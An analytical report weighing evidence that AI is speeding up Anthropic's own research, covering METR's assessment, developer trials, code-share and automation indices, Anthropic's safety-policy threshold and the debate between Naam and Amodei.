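Anthropic's internal data suggest another speed-up, starting around October 2025. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic's systems gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index before the speed-up and about 29 after it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

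Whether progress appears to have accelerated depends largely on which AI systems the analysis includes. METR had scores for three unreleased systems that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi thinks the public systems alone could reasonably suggest one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased systems rule this out. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest systems, was 1.7.

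*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' systems lowers the estimate to 1.4. It also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests. METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its rapid progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If competitors had tuned their earlier systems more closely to these tests, their old scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low.

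If one company was catching up with its rivals, that would help explain how its rate of progress could double while the best score on the Epoch index rose at the same pace as before. Another possible reason is that the index only includes systems that companies let outsiders test. If companies keep their best systems private for longer, the public trend falls behind the real one.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites further reasons for caution from METR's report. The tests cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The twofold estimate is the best available for Anthropic, but it doesn't cover AI as a whole.

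### Whether AI caused the speed-up

AI doing research probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. Even in early 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up (see the section on research effort). People developed reasoning models, and progress accelerated before AI could do much to help.

METR's case that AI caused most of the later speed-up at Anthropic relies partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't account for how long it lasted. METR thinks other causes did play a large part in late 2025.

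That argument isn't enough without the evidence Anthropic redacted. Reasoning models were also a breakthrough, and the faster trend that followed them lasted at least two years. A second breakthrough in training could have had the same effect. METR may have good evidence against this in the redacted material, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Without it, outsiders can't check METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

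### What the developer trials found

A more direct test measures how much AI speeds up individual programmers. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

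In follow-up results METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no speed-up. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This reluctance probably made AI look less useful than it was, and it makes this kind of experiment harder to run as AI improves.

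The trials are good evidence that ordinary developers got only a modest benefit from the AI of 2025. They are little evidence about Anthropic's staff in October 2026, who were using much stronger systems. But the first trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said the company's latest system made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size and the way the company framed the questions.

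Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report, assumes that AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of computing power, as the AI 2027 model did. If algorithms had contributed half of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times.

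New algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so for algorithms to improve two to three times faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported.

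The agreement doesn't strongly support either number, because Cotra's result is very sensitive to the size of the overall speed-up. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3 (the low end of METR's range) requires researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast before the allowance for harder ideas. A speed-up of 3 requires them to work 25 times as fast. Almost any figure staff might have reported would fall within that range.

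### Code, research and finished products

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share measures who writes the code, not how fast the company makes progress. It could be the same whether engineers produced five times as much code as before or the same amount with less typing.

Writing code may also not be what limits progress. In an example from a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as much code. A larger increase would mean that the other work had become faster too, or that people were writing code that needs less thought and is probably worth less.

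The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The extra code either didn't become finished products or became products that few people wanted. In AI research, a large rise in coding should also bring a smaller rise in progress, because researchers still have to choose good experiments and wait for the results, even though companies can use an improvement internally without finding customers for it.

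For its index of research automation, Anthropic divided its research, including work other than coding, into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one AI does. The share that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in the following months. No task was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members agreed exactly 35% of the time.

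The index rose quickly, but its monthly gains of 2, 9, 2, 8 and 4 percentage points don't show a steadily increasing rate. Anthropic's faster trend began in October 2025, five months before Claude led even 1% of the work. If the index is roughly right, AI-led research can't have started the speed-up, though it may have sustained it. AI could already have been helping in smaller ways when the faster trend began.

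### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July systems may plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

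Anthropic changed its position in November while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on the future systems it expects and its overall rate of progress. A document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this system has not met the threshold, though Anthropic calls this assessment uncertain.

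The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count progress it expects, so the November decision is partly a forecast. Someone who cites the decision as proof that progress has already doubled, and then adds further acceleration, would be counting the same expectation twice.

### Naam and Amodei

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI progress had not kept accelerating. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion that is already under way. The Epoch index's yearly gain had barely changed in two years, which supported his argument at the time. His argument is weaker now that METR has reported on Anthropic's unreleased systems, but one company's internal scores don't refute it for the whole field.

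Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view in the same month. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry and urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He has seen data that Naam hasn't, but he also runs a company whose value depends on how capable people expect its AI to become. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was more cautious in November, saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

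Naam and Amodei could both be right about 2026, because AI can start contributing to its own development while the rate of progress stays the same. They disagree more about what comes next, and the Epoch index should provide a test within about a year. If the best score rises from 174 at 15 points a year, it will be about 189 in November 2027. If the whole field matches Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, it will be about 203. The 14-point difference is twice the width of the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro, so it should be visible despite noisy measurements, as long as companies release their best systems and the tests are still hard enough to measure them.
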